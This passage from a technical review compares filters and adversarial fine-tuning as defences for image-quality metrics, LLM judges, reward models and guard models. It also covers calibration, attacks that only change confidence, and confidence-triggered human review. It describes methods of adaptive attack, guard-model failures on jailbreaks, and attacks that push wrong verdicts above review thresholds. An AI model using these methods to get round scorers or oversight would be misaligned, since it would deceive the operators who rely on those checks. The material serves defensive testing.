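- The attacker may make the same changes in both tests, and the tester measures them on the input as submitted, before any filter.
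- The attacker gets the same number of queries or gradient steps.
- The tester builds new attacks against each system.
- The results include accuracy on honest inputs and running costs.

A tester can easily build new attacks for only one of the two systems without noticing. Following the gradient of a fine-tuned scorer automatically attacks the defence, because the defence is in the weights. When the same program is run on a filtered scorer, it may use the scorer's gradient and leave out the filter. The tester then compares an adaptive attack on the fine-tuned scorer with a static attack on the filtered one, which favours the filter. The comparison favours fine-tuning instead if the tester adapts the attack to the filter but tests the fine-tuned scorer on inputs that fooled its old weights.

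If attackers get equal time against the filter and the fine-tuned scorer, the filter can look strong just because it is slow. The diffusion filter DiffPure took about 2.6 seconds per picture in the benchmark described below, so an attacker could run it about 230 times in ten minutes. In the same time, an attacker facing a fine-tuned scorer with no filter could take many thousands of steps. Giving both attackers the same number of steps avoids this problem, and the tester can report the computation separately.

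Most defences also have a setting that trades accuracy on honest inputs for robustness, such as the JPEG quality or the size of the attacks used in training. A tester learns little about either method by comparing a mild filter with training on large attacks. The tester should try several settings of each method and compare those that give about the same accuracy on honest inputs.

### An image-quality benchmark

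*Guardians of Image Quality*, the 2024 benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, tests 25 defences against 14 attacks on seven image-quality metrics that score a picture without seeing the original. The defences include 17 filters, six methods with mathematical guarantees, and adversarial training. The benchmark uses 1,000 viewer-rated photographs chosen to vary in detail, colour and quality. Attacks that use only the metric's output are slow, so they were run on 50 photographs.

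To test an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, the researchers attacked each undefended metric, stored over 215,000 altered pictures, and passed them through the filters. To test an attacker who does know, they joined the filter and metric into one model and let the attacks use the gradients of both.

They measure the damage in two ways. The first is the average score shift, as a percentage of the metric's range $R$:

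$$D=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f(P(x'_i))-f(x_i)|}{R}.$$

$D$ compares the attacked picture's score after filtering with the clean picture's score before filtering, so it combines the effects of the attack and the filter. Suppose a clean picture scores 60 without the filter and 50 with it, and an attack raises the filtered score to 65. On a 100-point scale, $D$ is 5%. The researchers also define a version that uses the clean picture's filtered score, $f(P(x_i))$, as the baseline, which would give 15%.

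The other measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the metric's scores and the viewers' ratings. If $d_i$ is the difference between a picture's rank by viewers and its rank by the metric, and there are no ties, then

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

An attack that adds 30 points to every picture leaves this correlation unchanged because the order stays the same. If only the worst of five pictures gains enough to come first, it moves up four places, the others each drop one, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0. The benchmark attacks every picture, while in a real contest perhaps one entrant in twenty cheats. Its correlations therefore don't show how much a single cheater could gain, and the score shift is a better guide.

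### Results for unaware and aware attackers

The table shows ten of the benchmark's rows. "Clean" is the correlation on pictures that nobody has attacked.

| Filter | Clean correlation | Shift, unaware | Shift, aware | Correlation, unaware | Correlation, aware | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60.25% | – | 0.453 | – | 0 |
| Flip | 0.768 | 9.78% | 88.30% | 0.710 | 0.356 | 0.01 ms |
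| Sharpening | 0.741 | 55.59% | 110.31% | 0.416 | 0.267 | 1.6 ms |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 11.87% | 32.40% | 0.703 | 0.651 | 27 ms |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 16.84% | 55.65% | 0.693 | 0.567 | 32 ms |
| Crop | 0.706 | 15.99% | 22.23% | 0.575 | 0.441 | 0.3 ms |
| DISCO | 0.688 | 8.59% | 55.27% | 0.677 | 0.505 | 72 ms |
| Resize | 0.688 | 14.09% | 81.06% | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.4 ms |
| Rotate | 0.667 | 10.73% | 19.23% | 0.582 | 0.502 | 4.8 ms |
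| DiffPure | 0.566 | 17.47% | 27.56% | 0.549 | 0.466 | 2,627 ms |

Against attackers unaware of the filter, the neural filter DISCO had the smallest score shift of all 17 filters, followed by flipping. Against aware attackers, rotating and cropping had the smallest shifts. Gushchin and colleagues suggest that randomness makes such filters harder to attack. This may be true, but their description of the aware attack mentions gradients and not averaging over random draws, and attacks tuned for randomness have often defeated random filters.

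Differentiable JPEG, a version of JPEG compression with a usable gradient, kept the highest correlation when the attacker knew about the filter, at 0.651. DiffPure's correlation was 0.566 even without an attack. On these averages, the same metric ranks unattacked pictures less accurately with DiffPure than it ranks attacked pictures with differentiable JPEG. DiffPure had the smaller score shift, 27.56% compared with 32.40%, but the operator would have to accept less accurate rankings even when no pictures are attacked.

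The results behind all these averages vary widely between metrics and attacks. The aware shift for differentiable JPEG is 32.40% ± 19.40, so small gaps between filters mean little. The researchers chose each filter's setting by its correlation on the attacked pictures, which makes the unaware results look slightly too good.

The benchmark has no result for ordinary JPEG compression against an aware attacker because JPEG has no usable gradient. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked ordinary JPEG with BPDA, the approximate-gradient method described earlier, in a test of software agents reading web-shop pages. Accuracy with JPEG fell from 40.0% against an unaware attacker to 8.3% against an aware one. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used agents rather than scorers, and its margins of error are wide, but it gives no reason to read the missing benchmark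 result as a sign that JPEG resists aware attackers.

### Why a flip fails, and a control it provides

A flip mirrors the picture from left to right. Photographs look about equally good either way, so the metric's scores on unattacked pictures barely change. An attack adds faint noise whose effect depends on exactly which pixels it alters, and mirroring moves every alteration to the wrong place.

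An attacker who knows that the filter flips its input can mirror the picture, attack the undefended metric as usual, and mirror the result back. Because a flip only rearranges pixels, the filter then restores exactly the picture that the metric overrated. In the earlier notation, $P(S)$ contains a mirrored copy of every input in $S$, so the filter does not exclude any input that the metric overrates.

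So a flip shouldn't help an aware attacker either. Its aware shift should be close to the shift with no filter, but the table lists 88.30% for the aware shift and 60.25% with no filter. The captions describe both as averages over all images and attacks, but the gap suggests that the two columns used different attacks, attack strengths or images. For example, leaving the weaker black-box attacks out of the aware column would raise its average.

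Comparing aware results with 60.25% could therefore mislead, because it would suggest that resizing, with an aware shift of 81.06%, makes the metric easier to attack. Measured against the flip's 88.30%, resizing gives a little protection, differentiable JPEG removes about 63% of the shift, and only sharpening clearly makes things worse, plausibly by amplifying the attacker's noise. The flip is only a rough control here because of the wide spread, but it is easy to add to a test, and a large difference between an aware attack on a flip and an attack on no filter is a sign that the two runs aren't comparable.

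Sharpening's shift of 110.31% also shows that $R$ can't be the metric's full possible range, since no shift could then exceed 100%. An earlier filter study, *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2024), took the range from the highest and lowest scores on a fixed set of pictures. Attacks can push a score beyond a range found that way.

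### Adversarial training and the missing labels

The benchmark tests adversarial training on only two metrics, Linearity and KonCept, because of the computation that training requires. The filters' averages cover seven metrics, so a fair comparison would recalculate them for these two alone.

Training a quality metric on attacked pictures raises a labelling problem that image classifiers don't have. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a faint attack, so a classifier's old label is still right. But the same attack may make the photograph look slightly worse. If viewers gave the original 6 out of 10, the attacked version might deserve 5.7, and nobody has rated it. Paying viewers to rate new pictures after every training step is impractical, and reusing the 6 trains the metric to ignore visible noise.

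Gushchin and colleagues lower the rating according to how different the attacked picture looks, which they measure with one of two other metrics, SSIM or LPIPS. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure by a fixed formula, while LPIPS uses a neural network. They trained with each metric against attacks that changed colour values by up to 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. SSIM with the smallest attacks worked best. Training on larger attacks reduced robustness overall but improved the correlation on clean pictures, which is the opposite of the usual trade-off. The main text gives this ranking without figures, which are in a supplement, so its tables don't directly compare filtering with training.

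In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) object to lowering the ratings. Viewers' ratings come from different studies, so developers have to match the scale again for every dataset. The metric that measures the difference may itself also be vulnerable to attacks.

They propose using clean pictures as anchors. Suppose an attacked picture's original had a rating of 6.0, and the same training batch contains clean pictures rated 5.8 and 6.2. Training penalises the metric only if the attacked picture scores above the better anchor or below the worse one. If the metric is accurate to within 0.1 on the anchors, each original rating is within 0.25 of an anchor on either side, and scores overshoot an anchor by at most 0.1, no score in the batch can be wrong by more than

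$$0.1+0.25+0.1=0.45.$$

A score is "wrong" here if it differs from the original rating. If the attack has actually reduced the quality to 5.5, the penalty still pushes the score up towards 5.8. Small changes in quality therefore matter little, but the method mislabels large ones. The researchers say they assume faint attacks. The bound also applies only to batches that meet its conditions, not to new pictures or stronger attacks.

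On one dataset, BiRQA's rank correlation under attacks absent from its training rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84. The gain over earlier defences was at most 0.05. BiRQA scores a picture by comparing it with the original, so these figures can't go in the same table as the benchmark's.

Developers can also train a metric to be less sensitive without labelling any attacked pictures. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) penalises the size of the metric's gradient during training. In its opening example, viewers rated a picture 30.9. An attack raised the ordinary metric's score to 98.6, while the metric trained with the penalty gave about 33. A small gradient also slows gradient attacks, so a tester should check such a metric for gradient masking before crediting the training with the improvement.

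### Later versions of the benchmark

Gushchin and colleagues published a larger version in 2025, with 30 defences and nine metrics. Their project page lists 17 filters, seven adversarial-training methods and six methods with guarantees, tested on four sets of pictures. They also collected more than 60,000 votes from viewers.

The public leaderboard run by a Moscow State University group (MSU, 2024) is less useful for this comparison because it ranks only filters, and only against attackers who don't know about the filter. Someone choosing a filter from such a ranking could pick the flip. The page lists no update after its alpha release in June 2024.

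### Smoothing: filtering, then a vote

Neither a filter nor adversarial training guarantees that the next attack will fail, but randomised smoothing provides a limited guarantee. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, scores them all, and combines the scores. The noise step is a rewriting filter, and combining the scores works like a vote.

The best-known version was designed for classifiers. To use it, Gushchin and colleagues divided each metric's range into ten quality classes, with two more for scores beyond either end. The system returns the most common class among the noisy copies. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower limit on the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ an upper limit on that of the runner-up, the class can't change while the attacker's change is shorter than

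$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the safe radius is about 0.32. Intuitively, a small change to the picture hardly affects the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

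Median smoothing keeps the scores as numbers and returns the middle one. If the attacker can move the input by at most half of $\sigma$, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy scores, because $\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.31$ and $\Phi(0.5)\approx0.69$. If the scores at those percentiles are 52 and 58, no attack of that size can raise the returned score above 58. A median works better here than an average because a few extreme scores barely affect it.

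The benchmark's results for these methods are as follows:

| Method | Clean correlation | Correlation under attack | Score shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, then vote | 0.63 | 0.59 | 2.51% |
| Noise, denoiser, vote | 0.78 | 0.59 | 11.34% |
| Noise, one diffusion step, vote | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.21% |
| Noise, several diffusion steps, vote | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.97% |
| Noise, then median | 0.67 | 0.64 | 10.21% |
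| Noise, denoiser, median | 0.79 | 0.75 | 12.57% |

Gushchin and colleagues conclude that these methods generally do better than plain filters. The evidence is weak, because each attack ran on only ten pictures. With so few, a true correlation of 0.75 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.2 to 0.94. Averaging over attacks and metrics reduces some of this noise, but not the part that comes from using the same ten pictures throughout.

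The score shifts aren't comparable with the filters' either, because they are measured from the smoothed score of the clean picture, while the shifts in the filter table are measured from the unfiltered score. Voting on classes also hides small gains, since a rise from 51 to 59 might stay within one class. The voting methods gave no answer in an average of 5% to 10% of cases.

The guarantees cover only very small changes, with an average safe radius between 0.18 and 0.20. A picture of the benchmark's size has 589,824 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.19 covers changing about 2,350 of them by one level out of 255. The smallest attacks used in the benchmark's adversarial training could change every value by two levels, which is more than 30 times that radius. The guarantees don't cover attacks of that size, so the smoothing results for them are ordinary test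 results that a better attack might overturn.

The other obstacle is computing time. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) used 2,000 noisy samples per picture in *FS-IQA*. If a metric takes 10 milliseconds per sample, scoring them one after another takes 20 seconds. The researchers also point out that noise can hide the compression artefacts and fine textures that a quality metric is supposed to judge.

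They solve this by adding the noise inside the metric. The large first part of the network runs once and reduces the picture to 512 numbers, and only the small final part runs 2,000 times. They report that this cuts running time by 99.5% compared with earlier methods, but by only 20.6% when the system also calculates the guarantee. To find out which pixel changes the guarantee covers, they treat the first part of the network as a linear function near the picture. This is an approximation, so their limit on pixel changes is closer to a good estimate than to a proof.

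### Combining the defences

A filter often lowers honest accuracy because the scorer wasn't trained on filtered inputs. DiffPure blurs pictures, according to the 2024 filter study by Gushchin and colleagues, and quality metrics give blurry pictures lower scores. Retraining the metric on blurred pictures with their original ratings could teach it to allow for the blur. But if the filter turns a sharp photograph and a slightly soft one into the same picture, the metric can't tell them apart even after retraining.

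The filter study instead tested methods meant to repair the picture. One sharpens DiffPure's output, and another copies the edges back from the attacked picture. Both did well against some stored attacks. But copying the edges back gives an attacker who knows about the filter an obvious place to put the changes, so that method especially needs to be tested against such an attacker.

Developers can also train the filter to suit the scorer. *Stochastic BIQA* combines median smoothing with a denoiser trained to keep pictures in the right order of quality. It reports better agreement with viewers' ratings than two earlier methods on three datasets.

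A filter that works well in front of a classifier may be a bad choice for a scorer. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested filters that compress and rebuild pictures, and found that only those producing realistic, high-fidelity pictures gave meaningful protection against strong adaptive attacks. If such a filter redraws a smudged dog as a crisp one, a classifier can still label it a dog, but a quality metric would score the filter's work instead of the original picture. Similarly, a judge given paraphrased text would score the paraphraser's grammar.

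The most thorough combination is adversarial fine-tuning with the filter in place:

$$\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\omega(P(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The training attacks then target the complete system, so the scorer is trained on what remains after filtering. The problem of missing labels still applies, and running the filter at every attack step adds computation. If the filter is random, this training may also remove part of the protection, as described earlier.

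A tester can't calculate the strength of a combined defence from the strength of its parts. If 40% of attacks beat the filter and 50% beat the fine-tuned scorer, 20% would beat both only if the two defences failed independently, and an attacker who knows about the filter looks for inputs that beat both. A combination can even be weaker than one of its parts, as when thermometer encoding with adversarial training turned out weaker than adversarial training alone. A tester therefore needs new attacks on each of four systems: the plain scorer, the filtered scorer, the fine-tuned scorer, and the fine-tuned scorer behind the filter.

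### Text scorers

For text, the existing studies each cover part of the comparison. Tamber and colleagues compare training methods for rerankers and reward models under one attack budget. Li, Xu and colleagues compare defences for LLM judges, but don't test each defence against attacks designed for it. The two studies use different scorers, attacks and definitions of success, so their success rates can't be compared.

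The four-system test would work for a reward model, with the same editing search and the same number of candidates for each system. If a system includes a paraphraser, every candidate has to be paraphrased before scoring.

That would be expensive. At DataFilter's upper price of $0.0005 per call, a failed search as long as those Tamber and colleagues ran would cost about $66, and 300 would cost nearly $20,000. A tester with less money could run a smaller search on all four systems and report the full curves.

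### Choosing between them

The choice between filtering and fine-tuning often depends on who has access to the weights. An operator who rents a judge through a public interface usually can't retrain it in the way described here, but can put a filter in front of it or average several calls. A company that trains its own reward model can also fine-tune it, and has a good reason to, since policy optimization will keep searching for the model's weaknesses throughout training.

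For operators who can choose either method, the one that takes less compute depends on the number of inputs. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once and leaves the time per input unchanged, while a filter adds time to every input. At 2.6 seconds per picture, DiffPure would use 100 GPU-hours on about 137,000 pictures. A flip or a crop would add very little time. Published times can be misleading, though. The benchmark's ordinary JPEG filter took 328 milliseconds and its differentiable version took 27, a gap that probably reflects the software rather than the method.

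When a new attack appears, an operator can change a filter in an afternoon. Retraining takes longer because it needs fresh attacks, a decision about what score each attacked input should get, and another round of testing. But a quick change helps only if the new filter stops the attack, and the attacker can adapt quickly too. If the attack exploits a feature that the scorer overrates in ordinary-looking inputs, such as strong contrast or a confident tone, retraining is the better option because filtering out that feature would damage honest work.

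Filtering and fine-tuning also change the scores of honest entries. A benchmark that adopts either one has to rescore its old entries, or new entries will be scored on a different scale.

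## Check calibration with the filter in place and under attack

Many judges return a confidence with each verdict, such as a 0.9 probability that answer A is better than answer B. An operator can then accept the confident verdicts automatically and send the others to a person. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its verdicts with 0.9 confidence are correct.

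A judge that is calibrated on one set of inputs may not be calibrated on another. A filter changes the inputs that reach the judge, and adversarial fine-tuning changes the judge, so either can worsen calibration even if accuracy stays the same.

### Verdicts, rejections and rewards

If a judge gives marks instead of verdicts, the operator first has to decide what counts as correct, such as a mark within one point of the teacher's.

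A rejecting filter is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the inputs with a suspicion value of 0.8 are attacks. Like precision, calibration depends on how common attacks are. If a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the inputs are attacks, a value of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of only about 4% on a platform where 1% are. The operator can still set a useful threshold on the platform's own inputs, because a threshold depends only on the order of the values. In *Refining Input Guardrails*, Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) ran the detector PromptGuard on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety rules) and on harmless everyday questions. It flagged 98.2% of the jailbreaks and 99.8% of the harmless questions. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, however, PromptGuard hardly affected an agent's ordinary tasks. The two studies may have used different versions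 or settings.

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If response A scores 3 and response B scores 1, A has a 0.88 probability of being preferred to B. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same probability, so a single score can't be read as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that anyone who needs a probability for a single response, for example to decide which responses to block, has to add a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities.

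A filter that lowers both scores by one point leaves the probability at 0.88. A filter that halves the difference between the scores reduces the probability to 0.73. A paraphraser might do this by making weak and strong answers more alike. The reward model still scores A higher, so its accuracy doesn't change. But if A really wins 88% of such comparisons, the filtered reward model is underconfident.

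### Measuring calibration and correcting it

Suppose a filtered judge gives 100 verdicts, and the tester sorts them into three groups, called bins, by confidence:

| Verdicts | Confidence | Share right | Gap | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. With $n_b$ verdicts in bin $b$ and $N$ in total,

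$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the average confidence. Here it is $0.2\times0.05+0.3\times0.05+0.5\times0.15=0.10$.

ECE can make a useless confidence look perfect. The judge is right 73% of the time overall, so if it gave every verdict a confidence of 0.73, its ECE would be zero, but the operator couldn't tell which verdicts to check. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns about this problem. The Brier score helps to detect it. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

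$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A constant confidence of 0.73 scores 0.197, while confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which match the three bins exactly, score 0.191. The judge's original confidences score 0.204, which is worse than the constant in this example.

Temperature scaling corrects confidences that are too extreme. It converts each confidence $p$ to log-odds, divides by a number $T$, and converts the result back:

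$$p_{\text{new}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

A $T$ above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5. The last column of the table uses $T=2$, which cuts the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.04. For a reward model, the tester divides the score difference by $T$. In practice, the tester chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples. The correction never changes which of two verdicts has the higher confidence, so it can't make a judge better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

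Reward models also need a balanced test set. Suppose a reward model gives the better response a probability of 0.8 in 80 pairs and 0.2 in another 20. If the tester always lists the better response first, the first response wins every time, and the ECE is 0.32. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, includes each pair in both orders. The first response then wins 80 of the 100 comparisons where the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and 20 of the 100 where the model gives it 0.2, so the ECE is correctly zero. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the measure to rankings of more than two responses.

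Judges can be badly calibrated even on honest inputs. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right 77.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.118 when asked to state its confidence. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.393. GPT-4o's ECE was higher when its confidence was estimated from agreement among ten repeated verdicts (0.471) or from the probabilities of the answer tokens (0.451).

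Training can improve calibration substantially. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts probabilities for ordered quality ratings. On the RewardBench benchmark, its best version had an ECE of 0.052 and an accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 0.267 and 69.6% for the baseline.

### Recalibrating on filtered inputs

A temperature fitted without the filter may be wrong once the filter is running. For example, a judge may give confident verdicts on paraphrased essays because they read smoothly, even though the paraphraser has removed some of the evidence needed to judge them.

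Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied a similar problem in which the task changes instead of the filter. Their judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including arithmetic, coding and summarising. The researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations of judge and tasks. They also fitted the correction on 16 labelled examples from the new task.

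| Correction | Share of cases with a worse Brier score than no correction |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | 34% |
| Temperature from another task | 13% |
| Temperature from 16 examples of the new task | 9% |

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds and also adds a constant. The constant probably makes the method transfer less well between tasks, because it partly reflects how often answers were correct on the original task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 examples of the new task improved the score by the same amount.

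Each result used only 24 test examples, so individual comparisons are noisy. Sixteen labels may be enough to choose a temperature, but they are far too few to show that a judge is well calibrated. Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test to detect failed corrections. In simulated data, it caught only 13% of failures even with 1,024 labels.

To recalibrate a filtered judge, the operator should run honest submissions through the filter, record the judge's confidence, and compare its verdicts with teachers' verdicts on the original essays. If a rejecting filter runs first, the operator should fit the correction only on submissions that pass it, since the judge receives only those. The operator needs separate submissions to check the result, and must repeat the work after any change to the filter.

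Recalibration also changes which verdicts go to a person for review. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 and set a fixed penalty for leaving an answer undecided. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, even though it had improved the average Brier score in the main test. The operator therefore has to recheck the review threshold after each recalibration.

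### Why a good average says little about attacks

Suppose attackers alter 1% of a platform's inputs. The judge gives its verdicts on these with 0.95 confidence but is right only 10% of the time, so their own calibration error is 0.85. If $a$ is the share of attacked inputs, the error over all inputs is at most

$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{honest}}+a\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{attacked}}.$$

The attacks add at most $0.01\times0.85=0.0085$ to the overall ECE. If the ECE on honest inputs is 0.03, the overall ECE is at most about 0.038, which most operators would consider good.

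Attacks can even make average calibration look better. Suppose the judge gives verdicts on 4,900 honest inputs with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 98% of them right, a gap of 0.03. Adding 100 attacked inputs, of which the judge gets 10 right, lowers its overall accuracy to 96.2%. The gap shrinks to about 0.012 because the judge's overconfidence on the attacked inputs partly cancels its underconfidence on the honest ones.

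The tester therefore has to measure calibration separately on attacked inputs, using attacks designed for the filtered system. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured it separately on jailbreaks, though ready-made ones, in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). They studied nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 0.144. On the jailbreaks, its ECE was 0.349, although its F1 score was 92.8%.

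If both figures describe the same prompts, they also show that WildGuard's calibration error came mostly from underconfidence. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of its labels can be wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels, because the gap between confidence and accuracy equals that share even when confidence is 1. At least 0.21 of the 0.349 must therefore come from underconfidence. WildGuard was labelling most jailbreaks correctly but with too little confidence. An operator who blocked only prompts flagged with high confidence, to reduce false alarms, could let many jailbreaks through.

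A temperature fitted on one dataset did little to improve calibration on the others. Llama Guard, another of the nine, had an ECE of 0.090 on one set of prompts and 0.681 on a set of harmful requests. Temperature scaling raised the first to 0.120 and lowered the second only to 0.667. Liu and colleagues found no correction that worked for every guard model and dataset.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

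An attacker can ruin a classifier's calibration without changing any of its labels. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four ways of doing this on image classifiers, using small changes to the pictures. The table shows the results for a classifier with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, when the attacker could see only the classifier's outputs:

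| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Lower every confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Raise every confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Lower it for right labels, raise it for wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Push it towards a random value | 0.514 | 0.558 |

Lowering the confidence took an average of 74 queries per picture. A test that measured only accuracy would miss all four attacks, because they don't change the predicted labels.

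The attack that raises every confidence looks mild when measured by ECE, because the classifier was wrong on only about 12% of pictures, which limits how much overconfidence can add. But this attack may be the most useful to a cheat, because it can raise the confidence of a wrong verdict above the threshold at which it avoids human review. A tester should therefore also report the share of wrong verdicts above that threshold.

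Detectors did worse on attacks that raised confidence than on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, the detector SpectralDefense separated ordinary black-box attacks from clean pictures perfectly (AUC 1.00), but its AUC for the attacks that raised confidence was 0.52, close to guessing.

Obadinma and colleagues then tested defences against the most damaging attack, which lowers confidence in right labels and raises it in wrong ones:

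| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three leading robust classifiers | 62.2–69.0% | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean pictures but gave no protection. Compression scaling, the researchers' own method, moves low confidences into a higher range. It relies on the classifier usually being right, so it helps when an attacker lowers the confidence of correct labels. It also raises the confidence of wrong labels, so it would be a poor choice for an operator worried about confident mistakes.

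Adversarial training improved calibration under attack but lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. It worked better on two other datasets, cutting the ECE after the attack from 0.397 to 0.079 on pictures of everyday objects and from 0.419 to 0.160 on traffic signs. Training on attacks that target confidence was less effective on all three datasets. The leading robust classifiers from a public leaderboard were already poorly calibrated on clean pictures.

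Adversarial fine-tuning may improve a scorer's calibration under attack, but it may also fail to do so or worsen calibration on honest inputs. For a reward model, the penalties used in fine-tuning could shrink all the score differences. This would leave the order of the responses and the accuracy unchanged but make the Bradley–Terry probabilities wrong. The tester should fit a new temperature after fine-tuning and then measure calibration on both honest and attacked inputs.

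### Can low confidence trigger human review?

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) and Tian and colleagues both suggest accepting a judge's confident verdicts and sending uncertain ones to people. This is a sensible way to save work on honest inputs. It is safe under attack only if the judge gives low confidence to inputs that fool it, even when the attacker is also trying to raise that confidence.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tried to train image classifiers to do this. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right label with high confidence on an attacked picture. Their method, CCAT, teaches it to become less certain as the change grows. If $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ the largest change used in training, the target puts a weight of

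$$\lambda=\left(1-\min\!\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

on the right label and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, a change of a tenth of the limit already lowers the target for the right label to about 41%. At the limit, every class gets 10%.

The system rejects pictures below a confidence threshold, set so that at least 99% of correctly labelled clean pictures pass. Stutz and colleagues attacked it by maximising confidence in a wrong label, and for each picture they kept the most successful of many attempts. The table gives the error rate under attack, leaving out pictures that the attacker can't get past the threshold. Ordinary adversarial training had the same option to reject:

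| Attack | House numbers: ordinary | House numbers: CCAT | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind and size as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Twice the size | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Limit on the total length of the change | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT performed much better against the last kind of attack, which neither method had used in training. But many confident errors still got through, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than ordinary training against the attack used in training. The measured error rate also depended on how thorough the search for attacks was. On house numbers, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6% for CCAT, while combining seven attacks with many restarts raised it to 39.1%.

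Low confidence therefore can't be the only trigger for human review if attackers have a reason to raise the model's confidence. As with a rejecting filter, a tester can include the review threshold in the search and look for inputs that get an undeserved score with enough confidence to avoid review. If 60% of attacks on an essay judge raise the mark, and 45% of attacks both raise the mark and avoid review, the operator needs the 45% figure to know how many false marks would stand.

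Reward models could use a similar trigger. Some give a range for each score, often based on the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. *RewardUQ* counts a comparison between two responses as confident if their ranges don't overlap. An operator could send comparisons with overlapping ranges to a person. But an attacker can look for a response that all the models overrate, so this trigger needs the same test.

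Attackers can also lower the model's confidence to overload reviewers. For CIFAR-100 images with a starting confidence of about 0.9, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. If students did this to 1,000 answers and teachers spent two minutes reviewing each, the extra work would take about 33 hours.

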